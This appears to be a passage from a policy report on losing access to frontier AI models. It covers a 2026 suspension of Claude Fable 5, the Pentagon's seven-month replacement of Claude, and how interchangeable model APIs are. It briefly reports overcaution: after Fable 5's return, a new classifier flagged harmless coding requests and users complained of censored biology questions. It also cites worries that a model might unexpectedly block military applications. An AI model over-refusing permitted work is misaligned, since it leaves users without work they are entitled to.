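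Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality as requests came in, so it switched off both models for everyone. It posted a public notice at 12:50 am UTC, about three and a half hours after the directive arrived, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

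On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, and soon afterwards on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

Fable 5 behaved somewhat differently after it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that the model censored basic questions in the biological sciences. A hospital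 that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have had good reason to test it again in July, even though the model's name was the same.

### What happened in users' software

Each request to a model interface specifies which model should answer it. After the shutdown, requests for Fable 5 failed, and the effect on each company depended on how it had built the software around the model.

GitLab, a platform for storing and working on code, had no automatic replacement. Until engineers removed Fable 5 from the service, users who selected it in GitLab's AI chat got an error message and had to pick another model by hand, according to GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026). Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, moved its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8. The incident lasted nearly 19 days, from 3:04 am on 13 June to 10:08 pm on 1 July, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident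 #4596* (2026). Cosmic, another software company, also switched every agent and workflow to Opus 4.8 automatically. They stayed on Opus 4.8 after the ban ended unless the customer changed them back, according to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026).

Gateways are an especially useful test because their single message format is roughly what an interface mandate would standardise, and they did not prevent the errors. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) preserves a notice from Netlify, a web-hosting company, that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway were failing on the morning of 13 June. Another gateway, LLM Gateway, returned an explicit error to any application that had asked for Fable 5 by name. It suggested Opus 4.8 as a "drop-in" option but did not switch models for those customers. Customers who had let the gateway choose a model could carry on, because its automatic selection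 skipped Fable 5. Both groups had the common format, but the customers who got errors had not decided in advance which other model was acceptable.

That decision is harder for a critical deployment than for a document editor. An automatic switch keeps the service running on an untested model, possibly without the staff noticing. Returning an error message avoids accidental reliance on the wrong model but stops the service. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their validation procedures, customer commitments and sector rules before rerouting work, even to another Anthropic model. The firm was also concerned about integrations that automatically adopt the latest model. A company using one could have moved its work to Fable 5 on the Tuesday and lost access to the model on the Friday.

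### Where the demand went

The best public data on the suspension come from OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), by an independent commentator, grouped the marketplace's weekly traffic by developer.

| Week in June 2026 | All tokens | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM models) | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 28.9% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% | 24.5% | 8.7% |
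| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 25.3% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

The commentator concluded that GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, had taken most of the share that Anthropic lost. The daily figures make this doubtful. GLM traffic was lower than usual from 13 to 15 June, the first three days without Fable 5. It jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. A new and very cheap model would have attracted customers even without a ban. GLM also already had nearly 2% of the market in early June, when its earlier model was handling about 63 billion tokens a day.

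Anthropic's traffic suggests that many users stayed with the company after Fable 5 was gone. Based on its share of the total, Anthropic handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week, before Fable 5 launched. In the last week of June, its remaining models handled 5.63 trillion. Anthropic still lost share because the whole market grew faster. The totals do not separate Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's other models, so it is unclear from them how many Fable 5 users moved to it, though Notion and Cosmic both sent their customers there.

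Outside OpenRouter, the effect was modest and did not last. Hammond reported that the suspension was the main reason Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, but its annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that businesses' interest in cheaper Chinese models had no visible effect on the adoption of OpenAI or Anthropic.

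Fable 5 was easy to lose because customers had used it for only three days, and the research firm Forrester judged that few companies had integrated it deeply. In August, well after its return, it accounted for only about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools. An order against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would have done much more damage, and we can infer little from the June data about how those hospitals would have coped.

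### A second host and an older model

Customers could buy Fable 5 from Anthropic directly or through several clouds, but the order applied to the model itself, so they lost access on every host. At Anthropic's request, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, revoked access for all users in all regions, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). LLM Gateway lost its AWS and direct Anthropic routes at the same time. Having a second host did not shorten the interruption, and cloud customers waited a little longer for the model to return.

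A host that knew exactly who its users were might have been able to keep serving some of them. The directive covered only foreign nationals, and the government was willing to let named American organisations use Mythos 5 while the controls were in force. Verified access might therefore protect a US defence agency, but it would do little for an American hospital with foreign doctors and nurses, and nothing for Penda's clinics in Nairobi.

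Open weights protect customers better, because a government cannot easily recall weights they have already downloaded. It could still forbid companies under its jurisdiction to host the model, and then only customers with their own hardware could keep using it.

The nearest substitute for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, also made by Anthropic. Both models used the same interface, so existing customers could usually switch by changing the model's name in their requests and did not need an interface mandate. But Opus 4.8 was still available only because the government had limited its action to two models. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and an official who took the Amazon report more seriously could have used that result to withdraw Opus 4.8 as well. An order against the whole company would have removed every Claude model, much as the Pentagon's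 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk had already done for defence users in February 2026. Customers would then have had to switch to another developer's model, and a common interface would have helped them much more.

### Other ways to lose access

Governments are only one cause of interruption. The value of a common interface depends on how much warning the user gets and whether the developer's other models still work.

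| How the user loses the model | Example | Warning | Developer's other models | Would a common interface help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government order against a model | Fable 5, 12 June 2026 | None for customers | Available | A little |
| Technical outage | Claude models, 24 August 2026 | None | Often down too | Yes, with a rival model already tested |
| Retirement of a version | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, 15 June 2026 | Announced date | Available | A little |
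| Developer excludes a customer or country | Chinese-owned firms, September 2025 | Varies | Unavailable | Only if another developer will serve the customer |
| New terms or prices | Fable 5 subscriptions, July 2026 | Days | Available | Yes, a lot |
| Developer holds back a new model | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not applicable | Available | Rarely |

On 24 August 2026, errors affected requests to Claude models, including Fable 5 and the newer Opus 5, from 04:50 to 07:36 UTC. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026) dates the first public notice to 05:06, so a customer that relied on the status page would have learned of the problem about a quarter of an hour after it began. Switching to another Claude model, the fallback that worked in June, may not have helped because several of them had trouble at the same time. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse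 week* (2026) reports that errors also hit multiple Claude models on 23 June. Fable 5 was still suspended then, so some customers who had moved to another Claude model may have lost service a second time.

A common interface is useful in an outage because software can send the same request to another developer within seconds. The user still needs an account with that developer, enough capacity, and a model it has already tested, since nobody can requalify a replacement in under three hours. The replacement also must not fail at the same time as the original.

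Retirement is slower than suspension. According to the Claude Marketplaces newsletter, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, three days after it suspended Fable 5, and requests to the retired models then produced errors. A Fable 5 user whose backup setting still pointed to one of them would have found that the backup failed just when it was needed. A developer's newer models usually accept much the same requests, so the message format is seldom the main obstacle after a retirement. Users mainly have to find out how the new model behaves and get approval to use it. A common interface would make it easier to consider rival models at the same time, but users would still have to test them.

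Developers can also refuse to serve particular customers. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, even when those companies operated elsewhere. OpenAI had begun blocking requests from China in 2024. If both refused to serve a Chinese-owned firm, a common interface would have helped it switch only if the interface also covered an open-weight model or another developer willing to serve it.

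A change in terms can also rule out a model. Fable 5 launched with a rule that Anthropic would keep customers' data for 30 days to help it detect attacks, a change the company admitted "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital that had promised its patients that no vendor would store their records could not have used Fable 5, even when the model was working perfectly. An interface standard alone would not fix this, because the hospital would still need to find a rival with acceptable storage rules.

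Prices changed too. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic included it in several subscription plans for up to half of the weekly usage limit, and planned to charge separately for it after 7 July. After complaints, it extended that deadline to 12 July. A common interface would probably help most with price changes, because the old service keeps running while the customer tests a rival. Some customers already respond to price without a mandate. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35% in the part of the third quarter that Hammond covered, after it launched GPT-5.6 at a much lower price than Fable 5. A mandate would add to existing competition, and would most benefit customers whose software is hard to move.

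Finally, a developer can decide not to release a model widely. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, only to selected government and technology partners, so that organisations responsible for critical infrastructure could find and repair security flaws. Everyone else kept the models they already had. Withholding a new model interrupts service only if the developer retires the old one first. A standard interface cannot give customers a model that its developer withholds, though it might help them use a rival's model while they wait.

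## What did it take to replace Claude at the Pentagon?

Unlike Fable 5's customers, the US Department of Defense had time to build its work around a model, having used Claude since 2024. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to exclude Claude in March 2026, and staff did not finish removing it until early October. Most public information about the cost comes from officials and contractors, many of them anonymous. Several had a stake in making the change sound easy or painful, so the figures are rough. Even so, this is probably the fullest public record of a critical user replacing one frontier model with others.

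### One approved model

Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Software must pass strict security reviews before it may run there. Anthropic passed them in late 2024, before any other AI company, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, hosted Claude inside the networks.

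Analysts used Claude to organise satellite images and drone footage and to help identify possible targets, according to a Chinese-language summary of BBC reporting (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Others queried large datasets with it, and many of the department's programmers relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described the military's Claude as closer to a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. An agent that ran other systems would presumably have been harder to remove.

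The department's leaders seem to have noticed their dependence late. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, recalled a "whoa moment" when they realised how indispensable Anthropic was and that they could lose access to it (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). The American military had taught chip makers to expect demands for a second source, but it had not arranged one for Claude. By September, Michael was saying this would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic. He pointed out that a sole supplier might also fall behind its rivals, because the leading model changes from month to month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

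### An order with 180 days' notice

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. The company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws these dates from a court opinion. The 180 days ended on 2 September.

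Federal rules define a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. Critics objected that the government had used a tool meant to counter foreign infiltration against an American company. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes a letter from former defence officials that called this "a category error".

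The designation was severe, but the deadline was much easier to meet than the one in June, when users lost Fable 5 within hours. The Pentagon could keep Claude running while it prepared other models, and it clearly needed the time. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official conceded in mid-February that any break would require "an orderly replacement". The Iran war began the day after Anthropic's deadline expired, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he did not want troops to lose their tools during major combat. Had either side ended access immediately, the Pentagon would have faced all the disruption at once, some of it during operations.

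### What each part of the change cost

Installing another model took minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that replacing one model with another was simple.

The software around the model took more work. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies armed forces with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used many prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks) that engineers had built with Claude Code. Jeans and Stone of Reuters learned in early March that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software, but could not determine how long this would take. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, but nobody has published the cost of the rebuilding.

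Developers also expected to lose the agents they had built to sift through vast amounts of data when they moved to another company's tools, according to a March report in Air Force Times. Some employees delayed the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, which would have added to the work of moving later.

Certification worried contractors most. One said recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe and has helped the military adopt chatbots, thought it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

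GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat service for unclassified work, gives some idea of how long it takes to add a model when nobody has to remove an old one. The service opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok would soon follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, cleared for sensitive unclassified data. That was more than eight months after the launch, although the department by then badly wanted alternatives to Claude. Security approval may not have been the only cause of the delay, but the delay makes the contractors' pessimism about classified systems easier to understand.

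Users then had to learn the new models. People who had spent months with Claude knew which prompts worked badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition. Operators would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The most skilled users were the most exposed because they had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses in the most detail. This problem is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in software budgets, but it could be the most serious one in targeting or intelligence work.

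Meanwhile, some work slowed. An official told Air Force Times that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in programs like Microsoft Excel. Another senior official agreed that developers were frustrated by losing Claude Code but said they should not have depended on a single tool.

### Seven months, against the estimates

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks within hours of the government's first announcement against Anthropic on 27 February. Replacing Claude with them took much longer. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that just starting to move away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Marine Corps Colonel Arlon Smith told Rozouvan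 and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Corps chose to do without Claude in Maven almost immediately.

The Pentagon turned to several companies rather than a single successor. By 1 May, it had expanded its classified AI work to eight companies, excluding Anthropic, according to the DefenseScoop report listed in CSET's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). In June, it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July, contractors of the Air Force Research Laboratory still had to find and remove Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Chinese-language report on a leaked memo.

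On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day deadline, Michael told reporters that the transition was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish it by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago", which suggests early July at the latest, about four months after the order. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary.

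The BBC's sources said Claude remained in use until early October, including in operations against Iran. If that work ran on Maven, as one might expect, this is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. The work may have run on another system, or officials may have counted Maven's move off Claude as finished when only most of its users had moved, but this is unclear from the public accounts.

The period from the order of 6 March to 5 October was 213 days, so the department missed its own deadline by almost five weeks. Seven months is far longer than the minutes needed to install a model, but well short of Saunders's 12 to 18 months.

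Some advantages would help explain why the Pentagon beat Saunders's estimate. It approves software for its own networks, so its leaders could tell the approvers to hurry, whereas a hospital cannot order its regulator to hurry. Rival developers were eager for the contracts. Claude was also doing fairly contained work on top of other software.

Other circumstances probably made the change slower than it had to be. Many employees thought Claude was better than the alternatives and hoped to keep it. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to slow the phase-out, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and leaving Anthropic in a way that would let them return. So some of the 213 days were spent waiting, and a user with no hope of getting the old model back might have moved faster.

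How well the new models do the work is much less clear. Michael, who led the failed negotiations, said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. In March, one contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models had changed by September, so both could be right, but neither gave test results. Security approval allows a model to run on a network but doesn't establish whether it reads drone footage as well as its predecessor did.

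### Where the courts stand

The legal position is still unsettled. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of them, so the phase-out continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). In late August Judge Rita Lin struck down the other as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". On 25 September the appeals court upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting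 of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

### What would a standard interface have saved?

Even if every frontier developer had offered the same interface from 2024, the Pentagon would still have faced most of the costs that people inside and around it described.

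| Cost | What people reported | Likely effect of a standard interface |
|---|---|---|
| Installing another model | Minutes | Almost none, since this was already easy |
| Rebuilding Maven's prompts and workflows | Finished "months" before September | Less code to rewrite, but the prompts would still need work |
| Replacing the agents that staff had made | Developers expected to lose them | Some help, if the standard also covered agents |
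| Certification | Months, or 12 to 18 by one estimate | Small |
| Retraining users | Longer than the model change itself | None |
| Slower work in the meantime | Some tasks went back to Excel | None, without a second approved model |

The strongest case that a standard interface would have saved work is Maven, where Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. Its engineers would not have had to translate requests and answers between formats, but they would still have had to test whether prompts that worked with Claude produced equally good analysis from ChatGPT. Even if the standard had removed all of the work on Maven, the Pentagon might not have finished replacing Claude any sooner, because by Michael's account other systems were still moving in September, long after Maven was done.

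Most versions of a mandate would not have covered Claude Code. It is a finished product that Anthropic built around its models, so a rule about the model interface would not have required Anthropic to let customers run Claude Code on another company's model.

Many Pentagon staff could not have used a standard model interface anyway. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil has no API access, so staff cannot build agents with it or connect it to their email. The official claimed to do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, work that took four hours on government systems, though this is one person's estimate and compares two whole working environments rather than two models. An agreement among developers on message format would not have given these staff API access.

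A standard might help more with certification than the table suggests. Reviewers could perhaps approve the connecting software once and then concentrate on each new model. They would still have to review the model and the company behind it, and the Pentagon's complaint was about the company.

Defenders of a mandate can reply that it would help buyers prepare before a crisis. If connecting a second model had been cheap, the Pentagon might have kept one in place, paid for its certification early and let staff get used to it. Lockheed Martin provides some support for this. The company expected "minimal impacts" from the loss of Claude because it did not depend on any single vendor of language models for any part of its work. This was a forecast in a press statement from the week of the designation, but the contrast with Maven is plausible. However, Lockheed prepared without a mandate. The Pentagon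 could have done the same at any time after 2024 and had far more power than most customers to insist on it. It lacked a second model approved for classified work and had not made getting one a priority.

The change of models also left the military dependent on Palantir. Palantir's Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military once used to analyse data, the department's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Palantir can now offer several models inside Maven, which reduces reliance on any one developer while the military's reliance on Palantir grows. A duty on model developers would not address the reliance on Palantir.

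### Changing supplier to change the terms

The Pentagon changed supplier largely because it wanted fewer conditions on how it used the model, whereas companies usually want second sources because of price or reliability. In February an official complained that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block an application. The appeals court majority accepted a version of this argument when it wrote of overly constrained models that might shut down and cause military operations to fail. On this view, a supplier's usage policy is a concentration risk, since one company's decision could disable a tool that many units need at once. Amodei answered that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

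The Pentagon still faced some conditions after leaving Anthropic. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it amended its agreement after a public backlash. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to 吳, critics consider OpenAI's limits looser than the contractual bans Anthropic wanted, because OpenAI's limits mostly depend on what the law already forbids.

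A standby model would have given the Pentagon more leverage in this negotiation. The Pentagon could have dropped Claude in February without needing six more months of service from the supplier it was punishing, and Anthropic would have known that. But easier switching would also make it harder for any developer to hold customers to limits on dangerous uses, a drawback to weigh against the protection a mandate might give buyers.

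## How interchangeable are model interfaces already?

The amount of work a standard interface could have saved the Pentagon on Maven depends partly on how much Anthropic's interface differs from its rivals'. For ordinary requests the differences are small, and free software already translates between the interfaces. The differences matter much more when an application relies on features that the model's developer runs on its own servers.

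### Four formats and one tool call

Most commercial developers use one of four wire formats. OpenAI's Chat Completions is the most widely copied. Its requests are lists of messages, each marked as instructions, the user's words or the model's reply. Anthropic's Messages format keeps the instructions in a separate field and divides each message into labelled blocks. Google's GenAI format groups text into "contents" and "parts". OpenAI's newer Responses format replaces messages with a list of items, in which text, tool calls and the model's reasoning are separate entries. According to Ding (2026), in *LLM-Rosetta*, most newer developers, such as Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, adopt one of these formats.

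Suppose a clinic's software asks a model whether the clinic has any amoxicillin left, and gives it a tool called get_stock that searches the clinic's records. In every format this takes two requests, the first with the question and a description of the tool, and the second with the search result. The table compares the fields used for this exchange in two of the formats, based on OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's equivalent guide.

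| Part of the exchange | OpenAI Responses | Anthropic Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | `instructions` | `system` |
| The question | `input` | `messages`, in an entry with the role `user` |
| Limit on the answer's length | `max_output_tokens`, optional | `max_tokens`, required |
| The tool's name and purpose | `name` and `description`, with `type` set to `function` | `name` and `description` |
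| The inputs the tool takes | `parameters` | `input_schema` |
| The model's call to the tool | An item of type `function_call` | A block of type `tool_use` |
| The inputs the model chose | `arguments`, a string of text | `input`, structured data |
| The label that identifies the call | `call_id` | `id` |
| The result of the search | An item of type `function_call_output` | A `tool_result` block in a new user message |

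In most rows, the two formats differ only in the names they use. Both describe a tool's inputs in a notation called JSON Schema, so a programmer can often copy that description unchanged. A few rows need slightly more work. OpenAI sends the model's chosen inputs as text that the software must decode, while Anthropic sends them ready to use. A competent programmer, or a coding agent, could probably write the conversion for this clinic within a day.

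The formats keep changing, however. OpenAI recommends Responses for all new projects, and its *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through Responses. A clinic that built its stock search on Chat Completions would have to rewrite the connection to use Astra, even though it kept the same supplier. Google made a new interface the default for its Gemini models in June 2026, and its *Interactions API* now describes generateContent, the GenAI format's original interface, as legacy but still fully supported. New agent features will come only through the new interface, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*. The companies behind two of the four formats therefore already steer new customers away from them, so a law that required a specific format could mandate one that its own developer is replacing.

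### How translation works

Translating directly between every pair of n formats takes n(n − 1)/2 two-way translators, which is six for four formats and 45 for ten. Converting each format to and from one shared intermediate form takes only n converters, which is four for four formats and ten for ten. The saving is modest today but grows as formats are added, because a fifth format would need one new converter instead of four new translators.

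LLM-Rosetta, an open-source program by Peng Ding of the University of Chicago, works this way. Its shared form has nine kinds of content, including text, images, files, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. When the clinic's request arrives in Anthropic's format, the program recognises the format from its fields and converts the request to the shared form, where `input_schema` becomes `parameters`. It then converts that to the target model's format, forwards the request, and runs the same steps in reverse on the answer.

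Streaming, in which an interface delivers an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, is harder to translate. Each piece from Google repeats the whole answer so far, while the other formats send only what is new, so the program has to work out what each Google piece added. The shared form has ten more types for streaming events.

LLM-Rosetta passed all of its 1,364 tests. Most check the converter for a single format, for example by converting a request to the shared form and back and comparing the result with the original. Ding acknowledges that this is the easier task. A customer who replaces Claude with GPT needs requests converted from one company's format to another's, and Ding ran only ten tests of this, spread over the six pairs. All ten conversions preserved the text, roles, tool names and inputs, and images. Ding wrote most of the tests along with the program, so they may share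 its mistakes, although the program passed six tests that an outside project maintains.

Ten tests are few, but the result is believable because the formats differ mainly in how they arrange the same information. Real use at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also supports it. LLM-Rosetta replaced about 2,000 lines of hand-written translation code in the gateway that gives the laboratory's researchers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The new version went through 13 trial releases, which exposed errors such as streaming events that arrived in an inconsistent order. Translation also adds little delay. Converting a request from Chat Completions to Anthropic's format took 0.024 to 0.076 milliseconds, compared with a network delay of at least 50 milliseconds.

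### Gateways and the Model Context Protocol

Most customers who want translation between model interfaces get it from a gateway. LiteLLM, open-source software that a company can run itself, accepts requests in the Chat Completions format and passes them to more than 100 providers. OpenRouter is a hosted marketplace that does the same job, so its customers depend on one more company that can fail.

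LiteLLM uses OpenAI's Chat Completions as its common format. Ding points out that this format has no place for some of other developers' features, such as Anthropic's caching controls or the metadata Google attaches to answers based on a search. A neutral format like LLM-Rosetta's can carry these details, but they are still lost if the target model has no equivalent. Ding recommends LiteLLM as more practical for customers who only need to forward requests to many providers.

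The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises a different interface, the one through which an AI application finds and uses outside tools and data sources. The clinic could write one MCP server for its stock records, and any application that supports MCP could then search them. MCP has spread quickly. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found MCP in eight.

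The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how AI applications connect to tools and data. It does not cover the interface to the model, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that models are already interchangeable. If a clinic's application uses MCP to search stock records, it still has to describe that search to the model in the model's own format, which lists the search's inputs under `parameters` for one developer and `input_schema` for another. MCP can still reduce switching costs, because the clinic keeps its connection to the stock records when it changes models. For an organisation with dozens of connected databases, this could save more work than a common message format would.

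### An open specification

Early in 2026, OpenAI released Open Responses, an open specification of the model interface adapted from its own Responses format. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) reports that the aim is to let developers switch between proprietary and open models without rewriting their integration code. A technical steering committee runs the project under Open Responses' *Technical Charter*.

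The Open Responses website lists twelve backers, including OpenAI, Nvidia, AWS, Databricks, Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open-weight models) and OpenRouter. Anthropic and Google are not on the list. So only one of the two developers that dominate spending in Ramp's data backs the open specification.

Adoption is easier to see among hosts than among rival developers. AWS had already begun to accept the Responses format in December 2025, and told customers that existing code needed only a new address (*Amazon Bedrock now supports Responses API from OpenAI*, 2025). In *Open Responses*, Simon Willison wrote that this was the standardisation effort he had most wanted, and that he expected OpenRouter's support alone to make the specification usable with almost every existing model. This is plausible, but it relies on OpenRouter to translate for developers that have not adopted the standard.

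OpenAI has an obvious interest in its API format becoming the default. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out that competitors would then have to adapt to OpenAI's approach. Developing a standard through a more neutral body might not avoid this problem. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, also took OpenAI's Responses API as its reference. The draft was due to expire in April 2026.

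Open Responses' *Specification* also lets developers add as much as they like to an interface, provided it contains everything in the standard. A developer could therefore comply fully with a mandate based on the standard and still keep its most attractive features outside it. The *Specification* requires developers to put their own name in front of any new type of item, and warns customers not to assume that such items will work elsewhere. The naming rule is still useful because a hospital's engineers could search their code for those prefixes and find many of the places where they depend on one company.

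Companies can probably copy a rival's interface legally in the United States, though the law is not entirely settled. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Java code when it copied them for Android. The lines declared commands that Java programmers already knew, so copying them let those programmers write Android software. Google wrote its own code to carry out the commands. The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the declarations, so a developer that copied a wire format today would still have to rely on fair use, which depends on the facts of each case, or argue that copyright does not apply. The facts look favourable, because a wire format is much smaller than the copied Java code and the copier writes everything behind it. Intel's copyright in its microcode is a poor guide here, because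 microcode carries out instructions instead of just declaring them.

### What does not translate

Anthropic has published the limits of its compatibility layer, which accepts requests in the Chat Completions format. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* presents the layer mainly as a way to test Claude and lists 26 general settings, 14 of which the layer ignores. One is `reasoning_effort`, which controls how hard an OpenAI model works on a problem before it answers. If a clinic's software asked for high effort, Claude would answer without applying the setting, and the software would get no error. The layer also ignores the setting that forces a tool call to match the tool's description exactly, so the stock search might receive inputs it cannot use.

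An error would be safer, because the clinic's engineers would know that something needed fixing. Some settings do produce one, including temperature, which programmers often set to zero to make a model's answers more consistent. Recent Claude models reject any request sent through the layer with a temperature below one, and OpenAI tells customers to remove the setting from GPT-6 requests unless they turn reasoning off. A prompt that depended on temperature zero would need new testing on either company's latest models.

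**Hidden reasoning** is a harder problem because developers often keep the text of a model's reasoning private. OpenAI's reasoning models produce reasoning items that the customer must send back with the results of any tool call, so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Open Responses lets each developer encrypt this reasoning in its own format. If OpenAI's service failed after a clinic's agent had made three tool calls, the software could pass the question, the calls and the results to Claude, but Claude could not read the encrypted reasoning and would have to work out again what to do next. A tool like Penda's AI Consult would not have this problem, because it sends each request separately.

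Stored conversations can also lock customers in. OpenAI's Responses interface stores answers by default, and a customer can continue a conversation by sending an identifier instead of the full history. Other companies cannot look up that identifier, so a customer who relied on it and kept no copy of the history could not pass the history to a second source during an outage.

**Prompt caching** affects cost and speed more than correctness. If many requests begin with the same long text, such as clinical guidelines, a developer can keep the processed version and charge less to reuse it. Anthropic lets customers mark where the reusable part ends, and Ding found no counterpart to these markers in Google's format. Anthropic's compatibility layer does not support caching. A backup without caching would still be enough for an emergency, but it might be too expensive to be a credible threat in a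 price negotiation.

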